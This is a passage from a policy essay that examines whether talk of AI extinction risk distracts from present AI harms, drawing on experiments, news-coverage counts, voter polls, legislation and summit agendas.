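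Tests also need penalties behind them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish banks that ignore them. He also noted that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. The November plan partly answers the first objection, since Amodei now wants the law to compel every company. The size of the penalty matters too. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, an amount Anthropic earned in about eight minutes last summer. Europe's AI Act instead allows a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover for the maker of a general-purpose model.

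Pre-emption may matter most, because it decides whether states can repair a weak federal law. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, will have to choose between a federal law that sets only a minimum standard and one that also sets a maximum. A company that had weakened the bill in Washington would have to win the same argument again in California, New York and Illinois unless the federal law set a maximum.

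## What distraction means, and which problems should come first

By distraction, critics mean that one problem gets less attention, money or action because another problem gets attention. When Congress takes up AI in 2027, for example, the more time it spends on dangerous models, the less it will have for data center pollution and faulty hiring software. Critics fear that lawmakers will divide their time based on talk of extinction.

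That definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Suppose a city newspaper runs ten stories in a month about AI ending the world and none about the software that the city's welfare office uses to flag fraud. The extinction stories were a distraction if the editor took a reporter off the welfare story to write them. But if nobody at the paper had ever planned to look into the welfare office, they didn't reduce coverage of it, and may have replaced football stories instead.

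### Intended distraction and distraction as a side effect

Mulgan accuses AI companies of using "deliberate strategies of distraction". He says that vague statements about the end of humanity keep journalists and politicians from thinking about facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright abuses. To prove this, a critic would need evidence of what the companies intended, such as internal emails, and evidence that those subjects got less attention as a result. Mulgan infers the intention mostly from how the companies behave.

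Distraction can happen without anyone intending it. An editor may take a reporter off another subject to cover the risk of extinction from AI because those stories attract readers, and the researcher interviewed may believe what they said. An intended distraction can also fail, for example if an executive brings up extinction to change the subject and reporters keep asking about copyright.

Lennard's argument is about the effects of talk of existential risk. She thinks people could waste a lot of time on what the executives believe, because such talk is convenient for the executives whether or not they mean it.

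But even if a distraction would be convenient for the executives, that doesn't show that anyone was distracted. Lennard also calls the timing of the September warnings suspicious, because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. The timing is suspicious only if somebody chose it, so this is again an argument about motives. Coxon's resignation a few days earlier explains the timing at least as well. If the executives did hope to make people forget about data centers, they failed. Two months later, investors were selling AI shares because they feared stricter rules on data centers.

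Some executives make the distraction charge themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta later opposed SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic risks from AI. Talk of present harms can therefore also be convenient for a company facing regulation of future ones.

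### Two rivals for attention

The neglected problems might be AI's present harms or social concerns unrelated to AI. Lennard is mainly worried about present harms, such as data centers and AI weapons. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, is more worried about American government. He complains that the press spent a week on software that might kill everyone and hardly used the words "corruption" and "deregulation", even though the regulators meant to protect the public no longer function. Weak regulators make AI more dangerous, but they also affect drinking water and medicines.

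Richards and colleagues likewise feared that making extinction a priority would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper on whether AI would try to gain power, notes that doubts about existential risk make it more attractive to work both on AI's immediate harms and on poverty, global health and climate change.

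Talk of extinction could draw attention to one social concern and away from another. If it makes readers curious about AI in general, a newspaper may print more about wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, which would bring attention to the work of AI ethics researchers. If the newspaper has a fixed number of pages, it must then print less about something else, perhaps malaria, at the expense of malaria charities. Experiments by researchers in Zurich found that headlines about extinction didn't reduce people's worry about AI's present harms, but this doesn't show whether such headlines draw attention away from malaria.

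The same uncertainty applies to money. If a foundation has set aside $10 million for AI, funding research on loss of control leaves less for research on biased software. But a billionaire who gives $10 million to AI safety because the subject fascinates him might otherwise have spent it on a yacht, so his gift may not take money from other causes.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

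*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives a short version of the argument. A focus on unlikely but enormous risks diverts limited talent, funding and attention from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a longer version from newspapers, interviews and blogs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
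   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
   - AI companies get the public to discuss future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their legislation on possible future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
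3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, the authors ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the reasoning without trusting him.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. The paper finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused this growth. It argues instead that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. It adds that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. That is possible, but AI companies spend most of their money on building AI.

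The authors accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before AI, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. The authors concede that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they blame the profit motive for that lobbying and argue that fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

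Their answer about what companies get the public to discuss is less convincing. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and that Google took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm once it has become a public embarrassment, but not that companies raise such harms themselves. Their better example is that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about AI risks, which suggests that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of danger.

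In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from AI. At least that year, he did the opposite of what we would expect if concern about such risks distracted lawmakers from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise. Even if all four effects happened, present harms might not get less attention, because more attention to one subject doesn't always mean less for another. They do allow for some trade-offs. Developers worried about today's chatbots have good reason to remove racist text from the training data, but someone who fears that AI will escape control may think this does nothing about the main danger.

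The authors conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They are right about the version they reconstruct, but it leaves out the assumption most critics rely on, that attention is limited. Richards and colleagues add that people take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole society can become preoccupied with one subject. An argument based on these assumptions doesn't need to show that anyone invested more money or that executives dominated anything.

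### Whether worry runs out

Psychologists call a similar idea the finite pool of worry. According to this hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. A related hypothesis is that paying more attention to one threat leaves less attention for others.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test both, because billions of people suddenly faced a new threat. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked what people in the United States, Italy and China said they were worrying about and paying attention to, and what appeared on Twitter and in the news. As the pandemic took up more attention, climate change got less, but people did not become less worried about the climate.

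Worry may even spread from one threat to another, an effect that *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalization. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, during Russia's full-scale invasion. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were very or rather worried about suffering from climate-related weather within three years, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the hardest-hit people had 2.35 times the odds of being highly worried rather than hardly worried.

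This is evidence against a fixed pool of worry, but it doesn't prove that war makes people worry about the climate. The survey asked each person only once, so it can't show how anxious they were before the invasion, and anxious people may score higher on both questions. Other studies that Błaszczyk and Dyczek review are evidence for a fixed pool. In one, Argentine farmers who became more concerned about climate change became less concerned about politics. In another, after researchers mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression, Europeans whom neither crisis had directly affected supported climate policies less.

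A job applicant may stay just as worried about biased hiring software while her newspaper stops mentioning it, and if legislators respond to newspapers, she loses out. Surveys of public worry therefore can't refute critics whose complaint is about attention from the press or Congress. Sisco and colleagues give those critics some support, since they found that the pandemic reduced attention to climate change. But the pandemic and climate change have little in common, whereas AI's present and future dangers come from the same companies, so a reporter who investigates a company for one may come across the other.

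### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if buying more of one leads people to buy less of the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if it leads them to buy more of the other, as with printers and ink. Someone who says that worrying about existential risk distracts from present harms is claiming that the two concerns are substitutes.

Mowshowitz thinks the two concerns mostly complement each other. He argues that learning a new reason to fear a technology seldom makes anyone less afraid of it for the old reasons, so people should generally presume that claims of distraction are false. He makes exceptions for fixed budgets and for short-term repairs that won't work on more powerful systems, but he thinks most measures against one danger either help with the other or don't affect it.

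Research gives his view some support. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* points out that AI ethics researchers want transparency, so that people can see why a program refused them a loan, while AI safety researchers work on interpretability, which means finding out what happens inside a model. Both groups are trying to understand systems that nobody fully understands. But they can share this interest and still compete for grants, and the two groups still work largely apart.

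Some critics take the idea of complements much further. They argue that AI could cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor regulation. Since society already has good reasons to deal with those failings, they say, it has little need to fund separate research on AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues answer that researchers may have to study takeovers to learn which failings would lead to one. If critics count every possible mistake as a human failing, their claim is true of any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

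AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, takes a middle position. Writing for the group in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this stops happening when people treat extinction as overriding everything else. A funder who thinks that way has no reason to spend anything on biased software, however much the two fields have in common. This fairly describes someone who counts trillions of future lives, but many people who fear AI are afraid for themselves and their children, and they can rank extinction first without ignoring other problems.

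Measuring distraction is difficult even with good records. In the example below, a newspaper triples its coverage of AI in a year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All articles about AI | 100 | 300 |
| Articles on present harms | 80 | 150 |
| Articles on existential risk | 20 | 150 |
| Share on present harms | 80% | 50% |

A critic can say that present harms fell from 80% of the coverage to 50%, and a defender can reply that the number of articles about them almost doubled. Both are correct, but whether there was any distraction depends on how many articles on present harms the paper would have printed in the second year if nobody had talked about extinction. AI products were spreading fast, so the number might have risen to 200 anyway, in which case talk of extinction reduced coverage of present harms by 50 articles. If the number would have risen only to 100, talk of extinction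 added 50. And if the paper printed the same total number of articles in both years, the extra AI coverage replaced 200 articles about other subjects, possibly including climate or housing, whatever its effect on coverage of present harms.

### Comparing a certain harm with a possible catastrophe

Drawing attention away from a problem hurts efforts to solve it, but isn't necessarily bad for the world overall. If a newspaper drops its horoscopes to cover a flood, few people would call that distraction. The word suggests that the neglected problem deserved the attention more, so anyone who uses it as a complaint needs a view about which problems should come first.

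One common way to rank problems is to compare their expected deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. A problem certain to kill 100,000 people a year would kill one million over ten years. A 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people during the same ten years means 80 million expected deaths, 80 times as many.

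The two are equal when the chance of extinction multiplied by eight billion is one million, which makes the chance 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. If expected deaths are all that matter, someone should put AI ahead of the certain problem only if they think the risk is higher than that.

Informed people have given estimates on both sides of that line. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, mostly over short periods. The median estimates in the table come from the write-up of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute. The table compares them with the same certain problem, using about eight years to 2030, 78 years to 2100, and a constant population of eight billion.

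| Forecast | Chance that AI causes extinction | Expected deaths from AI | Deaths from the certain problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | 1.6 million | 800,000 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | about 30 million | 7.8 million |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 240 million | 7.8 million |

For the years to 2030, the certain problem is 100 times as important as AI on the superforecasters' estimate, but half as important as AI on the experts' estimate. For the whole century, AI comes first on both estimates. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about priorities if one is thinking about the next few years and the other about the whole century.

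The forecasters stopped revising these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, but more recent figures are no closer together. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that. On LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, the certain problem would still come first.

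### Objections to the calculation

#### The probabilities are guesses

Loi and colleagues object that surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements rather than observed frequencies, and that putting these judgements into a formula creates a false impression of precision. They also suspect that such formulas favour dangers that are easy to model. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against any threat, but few people try to estimate the probability of this slower route to disaster.

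*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people often have to act on rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch even though they had no large set of trials to give them an exact risk, and they were right. The comparison is useful, but those engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights and knew roughly how a seal could destroy a shuttle. The nearest equivalent for AI is the break-ins of 2026, and it is much less clear how those could lead to extinction.

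But the calculation doesn't need an exact number. Someone who is sure only that the risk over ten years is between 1% and 20% still knows that it is far above one in 8,000. If he thinks the risk could be anything from one in a million to 10%, the calculation can't settle the question. He could then ask, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends, which evidence would change his estimate and which precautions would be useful under many different assumptions.

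#### Tiny chances can dominate everything

In Pascal's wager, an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. A large enough finite loss can do the same. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for the doubt.

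Counting future generations creates this problem for AI. If extinction would also prevent 80 trillion births, the break-even chance falls from one in 8,000 to about one in 80 million. Almost any story about how AI might kill everyone would then take priority over a problem that kills 100,000 people a year. Loi and colleagues are right that present harms can hardly ever outweigh extinction in such a comparison.

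*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that people who warn about AI claim the risks are far from tiny. This answer works only for someone who believes them. A reader who suspects that the real risk is one in a billion should not let 80 trillion hypothetical people change his mind.

#### The living have claims of justice

Comparing problems by expected deaths means treating every harm as a quantity that a larger one can outweigh. Loi and colleagues reject this because they think human rights and dignity can't be weighed this way. If the police jail a man because a facial recognition program confused him with somebody else, he has a claim to be released and compensated, even if extinction is a bigger problem.

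This objection shows that a government may not wrong people to lower a distant risk. It is less helpful for dividing a research budget, since extinction would violate the rights of everyone alive, including the people AI already harms most. Meeting many claims of justice would also take almost nothing away from work to prevent extinction. For example, a police force can stop using a faulty program without taking any researchers away from AI safety.

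#### Extra effort may achieve little

A large risk is a reason to spend money only if the money would reduce it. As Hadshar notes, if nobody can do anything about the risk from AI, it doesn't matter whether that risk is high or low. Suppose a government can afford one of two ten-year programmes. One would save 500,000 lives by halving the deaths from the certain problem. The other would have to lower a 1% risk of extinction to 0.99375% to save as many lives in expectation.

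Such a small reduction sounds easy to achieve, and people who work on AI safety often find such numbers encouraging. But nobody could tell whether a programme had reduced the risk by that little or had raised it by helping companies to build more powerful systems. The government could check the other programme by counting deaths, so a cautious official might reasonably prefer it even if she accepted the 1% estimate.

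The effect of extra money also depends on how much others are already spending. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to divide an additional $10,000 among several threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. They may have thought that too few people were working on AI. Malaria and poverty weren't among the options, so the answers can't show that AI should come before them.

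### A disagreement about the size of the risk

Much of the dispute over distraction is about how large the risk from AI is. Suppose two people agree that newspapers ran 150 articles about extinction last year, and that without them there would have been 50 more about present harms. One thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and that the warning was worth losing 50 articles. The other thinks the chance is practically zero, and that all 150 articles were a waste. More research on newspapers wouldn't settle their disagreement.

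Bode calls the claim that software could cause mass extinction completely unsubstantiated. If he is right, the coverage he describes was a waste even if it displaced nothing important. If he is wrong, the press may have covered the right subject badly.

Experts have not settled the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and finds that the experts who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned. This pattern doesn't show who is right. Reading about AI safety may make experts worry more, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it.

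Agreement about the risk of extinction would not end every dispute. Two people who both put it at 1% could still disagree about whether research would reduce it, or about what society owes a man jailed because of a computer's output. And an executive who brought up extinction to avoid questions about his company's pollution at a hearing would be acting badly even if the risk were 10%.

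## What experiments, news coverage, laws and budgets show about distraction

Researchers have mostly found no distraction in what individual people worry about. Nobody has measured it well in newsrooms, legislatures or foundations, where most critics think it happens. Still, the records of these institutions are stronger evidence against some versions of the charge than others. Almost all of this evidence concerns distraction from AI's present harms, and very little concerns distraction from poverty or climate change.

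### An early attempt to check

For most of 2023, people argued about whether talk of extinction was a distraction, but hardly anyone checked. Late that year, someone who worked in AI governance and felt closer to AI safety than to AI ethics collected five kinds of evidence on the question.

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and "legislative attention" away from existing ones. At the end of that month President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as advanced AI. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive".

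Google searches for AI ethics researchers and their organisations mostly held steady or rose after the two open letters of spring 2023. In a simple statistical model, interest in extinction appeared to slightly raise interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly lower interest in copyright. For most other topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. On Twitter, critics such as Bender and Narayanan gained followers faster than before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August 2023, more than its three earlier grants to the group combined.

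The last kind of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism, where people could likewise complain that fear of climate catastrophe distracts from air pollution. Rich countries have cleaned up much of their air while worrying about the climate, though they might have cleaned up more without that worry.

The author admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. ChatGPT was raising interest in everything to do with AI, which could have hidden a loss of interest in present harms. Critics also gained attention by responding to the warnings. A reporter writing about the extinction statement might ask Bender for a reply, which would gain her followers without leading to any articles about wage theft.

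The question of distraction matters for planning, although by the end the author doubted that it mattered, since the real disagreement was about the size of the risks. A senator who has made up her mind about the risks still has to plan a year of hearings, and she needs to know whether hearings on one danger will use up the political will for hearings on another.

### What people worry about after reading about extinction

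The best evidence on individuals comes from the Zurich experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments online between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

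Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

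Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If reading about extinction distracts people, the first group should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between those two groups. An asterisk marks differences that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

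| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not less capable of causing immediate harm. In the first study, they made people think it was more capable of both. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

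The only result that looks like distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in the larger Study 3 and found a small rise instead. Their figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so Study 3 is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Still, the title of their article is firmer than their results, which they describe in the text as mixed. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

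Participants read five headlines on one day, so the experiment can't show how people respond to months of news. It can't show whether they slowly lose interest in biased software as stories about it become rarer, or whether they are influenced by what people around them are discussing. The participants also never had to choose how to spend their time, because each group read about one subject and then answered questions about all of them. A better test of limited attention would let people pick which articles to open, or give them $100 to divide among campaigns, and measure whether a story about extinction changed what they did.

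### Voters who expect extinction and rank it low

Hardly any voters who fear extinction from AI treat it as a leading issue, which suggests that this fear isn't crowding out other concerns. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

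A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% both thought extinction was likely and ranked AI that highly, so the other 4% who ranked it that highly must have had other reasons, perhaps worry about their jobs. If every voter named two issues, AI made up about 3% of the answers. Even if fear of extinction explained all of those answers, it could not have displaced much concern about health care or the cost of living.

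The result is odd, and it raises the question of what people mean when they tell a pollster that extinction is likely. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. The poll was taken before the break-ins and warnings of the following months, so it can't show whether opinion has since begun to change.

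Campaigners have found the same indifference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Their choices gave a ranking of the six themes.

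Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it came last in every group. The researchers also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the well-publicised letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots filled the news.

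Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand rules against AI's most severe dangers, including extinction. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children, because talk of extinction doesn't move people. If safety campaigners take this advice, their fear of extinction will lead them to publicise present harms. Some AI ethics researchers may resent the help, because a campaigner who talks about lost jobs to win rules on superintelligence may lose interest in the jobs once the rules pass.

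### What the news covers

Critics who complain about attention usually mean the press, and coverage from before the boom in generative AI gives a baseline for judging whether it changed. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year before the boom. It found that the newspapers were cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures.

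*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares the language of news articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. It found that the share of wording about warnings rose as much as threefold, and that references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that never specify a danger also became more common. Such a vague warning might make a reader think of killer robots, biased software or no specific danger.

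Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest count of the AI risks and harms that reporters describe, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that reported a negative effect of AI. The table shows how many of those articles mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention several.

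| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Articles about privacy, discrimination and similar wrongs outnumbered articles about existential risk by more than four to one, in a period that included both letters of 2023. This is evidence against the idea that extinction dominated the coverage. But some present harms received little attention. About 300 articles mentioned damage to the environment, compared with about 1,180 that mentioned existential risk. If reporters had written about power stations and water supplies instead of extinction, environmental coverage could have been nearly five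 times as large.

The figures have other weaknesses. A language model sorted the articles, and the researchers dropped six of their twelve categories because it sorted them poorly. One was the concentration of power, which many critics care about most. The "societal" category includes predictions of future unemployment as well as jobs already lost. Above all, the figures are totals for nearly three years, so they can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, used a different list of risks for six countries and again found that social, economic and environmental risks received the most coverage.

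More recent figures support the same conclusion. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for clients. The most prominent risk in 2025 was AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight, but by mid-2026 cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons had overtaken it. Job losses made up 13% of the objections to AI that Sanchis counted, monopoly power 9%, environmental impact 4% and bias 3%.

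#### Executives and good news

Business leaders dominate the news about AI. In 2018, nearly 60% of British articles about AI were tied to an industry product or announcement, and a third of the sources came from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Sanchis found that chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators in early 2026 and other senior executives another 25%. Academics made up 14%, campaign groups and think tanks 3%, and trade unions 1%. Among the ten most prominent executives, Musk, Altman and Amodei had a combined share of 75%.

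Coverage that quoted chief executives, however, was more positive than coverage quoting any other group, and it was largely about productivity, innovation and growth. Across all the articles, 67% of mentions concerned AI's opportunities and 33% its risks. Reducing the positive coverage would therefore free more space for present harms than reducing the warnings. If executives are drawing attention away from wage theft and surveillance, they probably do it far more often by announcing products than by predicting catastrophe.

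#### Coverage over time

To detect distraction, a researcher would need to track present harms month by month. The closest thing to such a record is a set of databases that collect news reports of AI causing harm or nearly doing so. Reports in one of them, the AI Incident Database, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to TIME reporter Booth (2026), and by October 2025 that year's total had already passed 2024's.

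The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs its own monitor and reports a different trend in the proportions. Incidents are getting more coverage, but they have fallen as a share of all AI news. A presentation of the same project's data, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), describes their rate relative to all AI events as stable. In both accounts, other AI news has grown at least as fast as coverage of incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining relative coverage while others are declining.

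These records show that reporting on present harms has not collapsed. But much of the increase in reporting must come from the spread of AI itself, which could hide a smaller loss.

None of these analyses covers September 2026, when the warnings peaked. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) accused presenters on the main American television networks of spreading panic. Bode, who shares few of Fox's political views, made a similar complaint about the press in general. Both were probably right that the news covered extinction heavily that week. But neither counted the stories or compared them with an ordinary week, so nobody knows what other news the warnings replaced.

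### What legislatures enacted

Laws are a better test of distraction than news coverage, because critics usually worry that distraction will stop governments from acting. The table lists some of the main measures since the warnings of 2023.

| Place | Mainly about present harms | Mainly about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024): bans social scoring and the scraping of faces from the internet, regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing | AI Act (2024): makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks |
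| United States, federal | Take It Down Act (2025): websites must remove intimate deepfakes on request | None |
| American states | Colorado and Illinois (2024) on discrimination, Tennessee (2024) on cloned voices, California (2025) on companion chatbots | SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York (both 2025) |
| United Kingdom | Offences of sharing (2023) and creating (2025) intimate deepfakes | None by the end of 2025, though the government had promised a law in 2024 |

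Legislators have not ignored AI's present harms to focus on the risk of extinction. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 American states adopted in 2025, and only a handful concerned catastrophe. Britain held the world's first AI safety summit and later passed legislation on deepfakes. When Senator Chuck Schumer organised nine private forums in late 2023 to teach his colleagues about AI, one covered "doomsday scenarios" and most of the others covered subjects such as work, elections, privacy and copyright.

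A defender of the AI leaders could overstate this evidence. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, so the later debate did not produce most of its rules on present harms. Counting laws also gives each one the same weight. Intimate deepfakes are a cruel abuse, but a ban on them places little burden on the big AI companies. Bills to limit how employers use AI have been harder to enact. In October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers.

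Those two decisions are about as close as the record comes to the pattern critics describe, in which a politician acts on catastrophic risks and leaves workers unprotected. But business opposition explains Newsom's veto at least as well as distraction does. He objected that the bill was too broad and would burden employers who use ordinary software. On the same day, he signed the law requiring makers of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide.

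The European Commission did something similar in November 2025, when it proposed delaying the rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing by up to 16 months. The duties for the most powerful models had already taken effect. Companies had complained about the cost of the delayed rules, and the technical standards they needed weren't ready. Colorado's legislature also postponed its AI discrimination law after businesses objected.

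The same people have often opposed both rules on AI bias and rules on dangerous models. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, he removed its provisions on both. The proposed ten-year freeze on state laws would have stopped states from enforcing either kind of rule. People worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination both lost when the order was revoked, and both won when the freeze failed.

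### Whether summit agendas narrowed or widened

International summits, at least the early ones, are the critics' best evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts that concern about existential risk had reached the White House and Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the four discussions of risk there dealt with misuse, sudden advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they were not playing down bias or unemployment but thought other international bodies and national governments could handle them better.

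*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a UK House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse images, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

If talk of extinction did push present harms off the agenda at the Bletchley summit, the effect lasted about a year. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 dropped "safety" from its name and gave it five themes, including the future of work and AI in the public interest. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, one of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

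Investment in AI gained more attention than present harms did, though. The Paris summit is remembered for Vance's speech against heavy regulation and for President Macron's announcement of €109 billion of investment. Governments had turned from the dangers of AI to its economic benefits, much as the newspapers give two thirds of their attention to its opportunities. Anyone who wanted binding rules, whether against biased software or against superintelligence, had reason to be disappointed.

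One public body did narrow its work in the way critics fear, though the example is small. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The institute also added a team for criminal uses of AI, including child abuse images, so it stopped focusing on one present harm and took up another, while continuing its work on the most dangerous models.

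### Where the money goes

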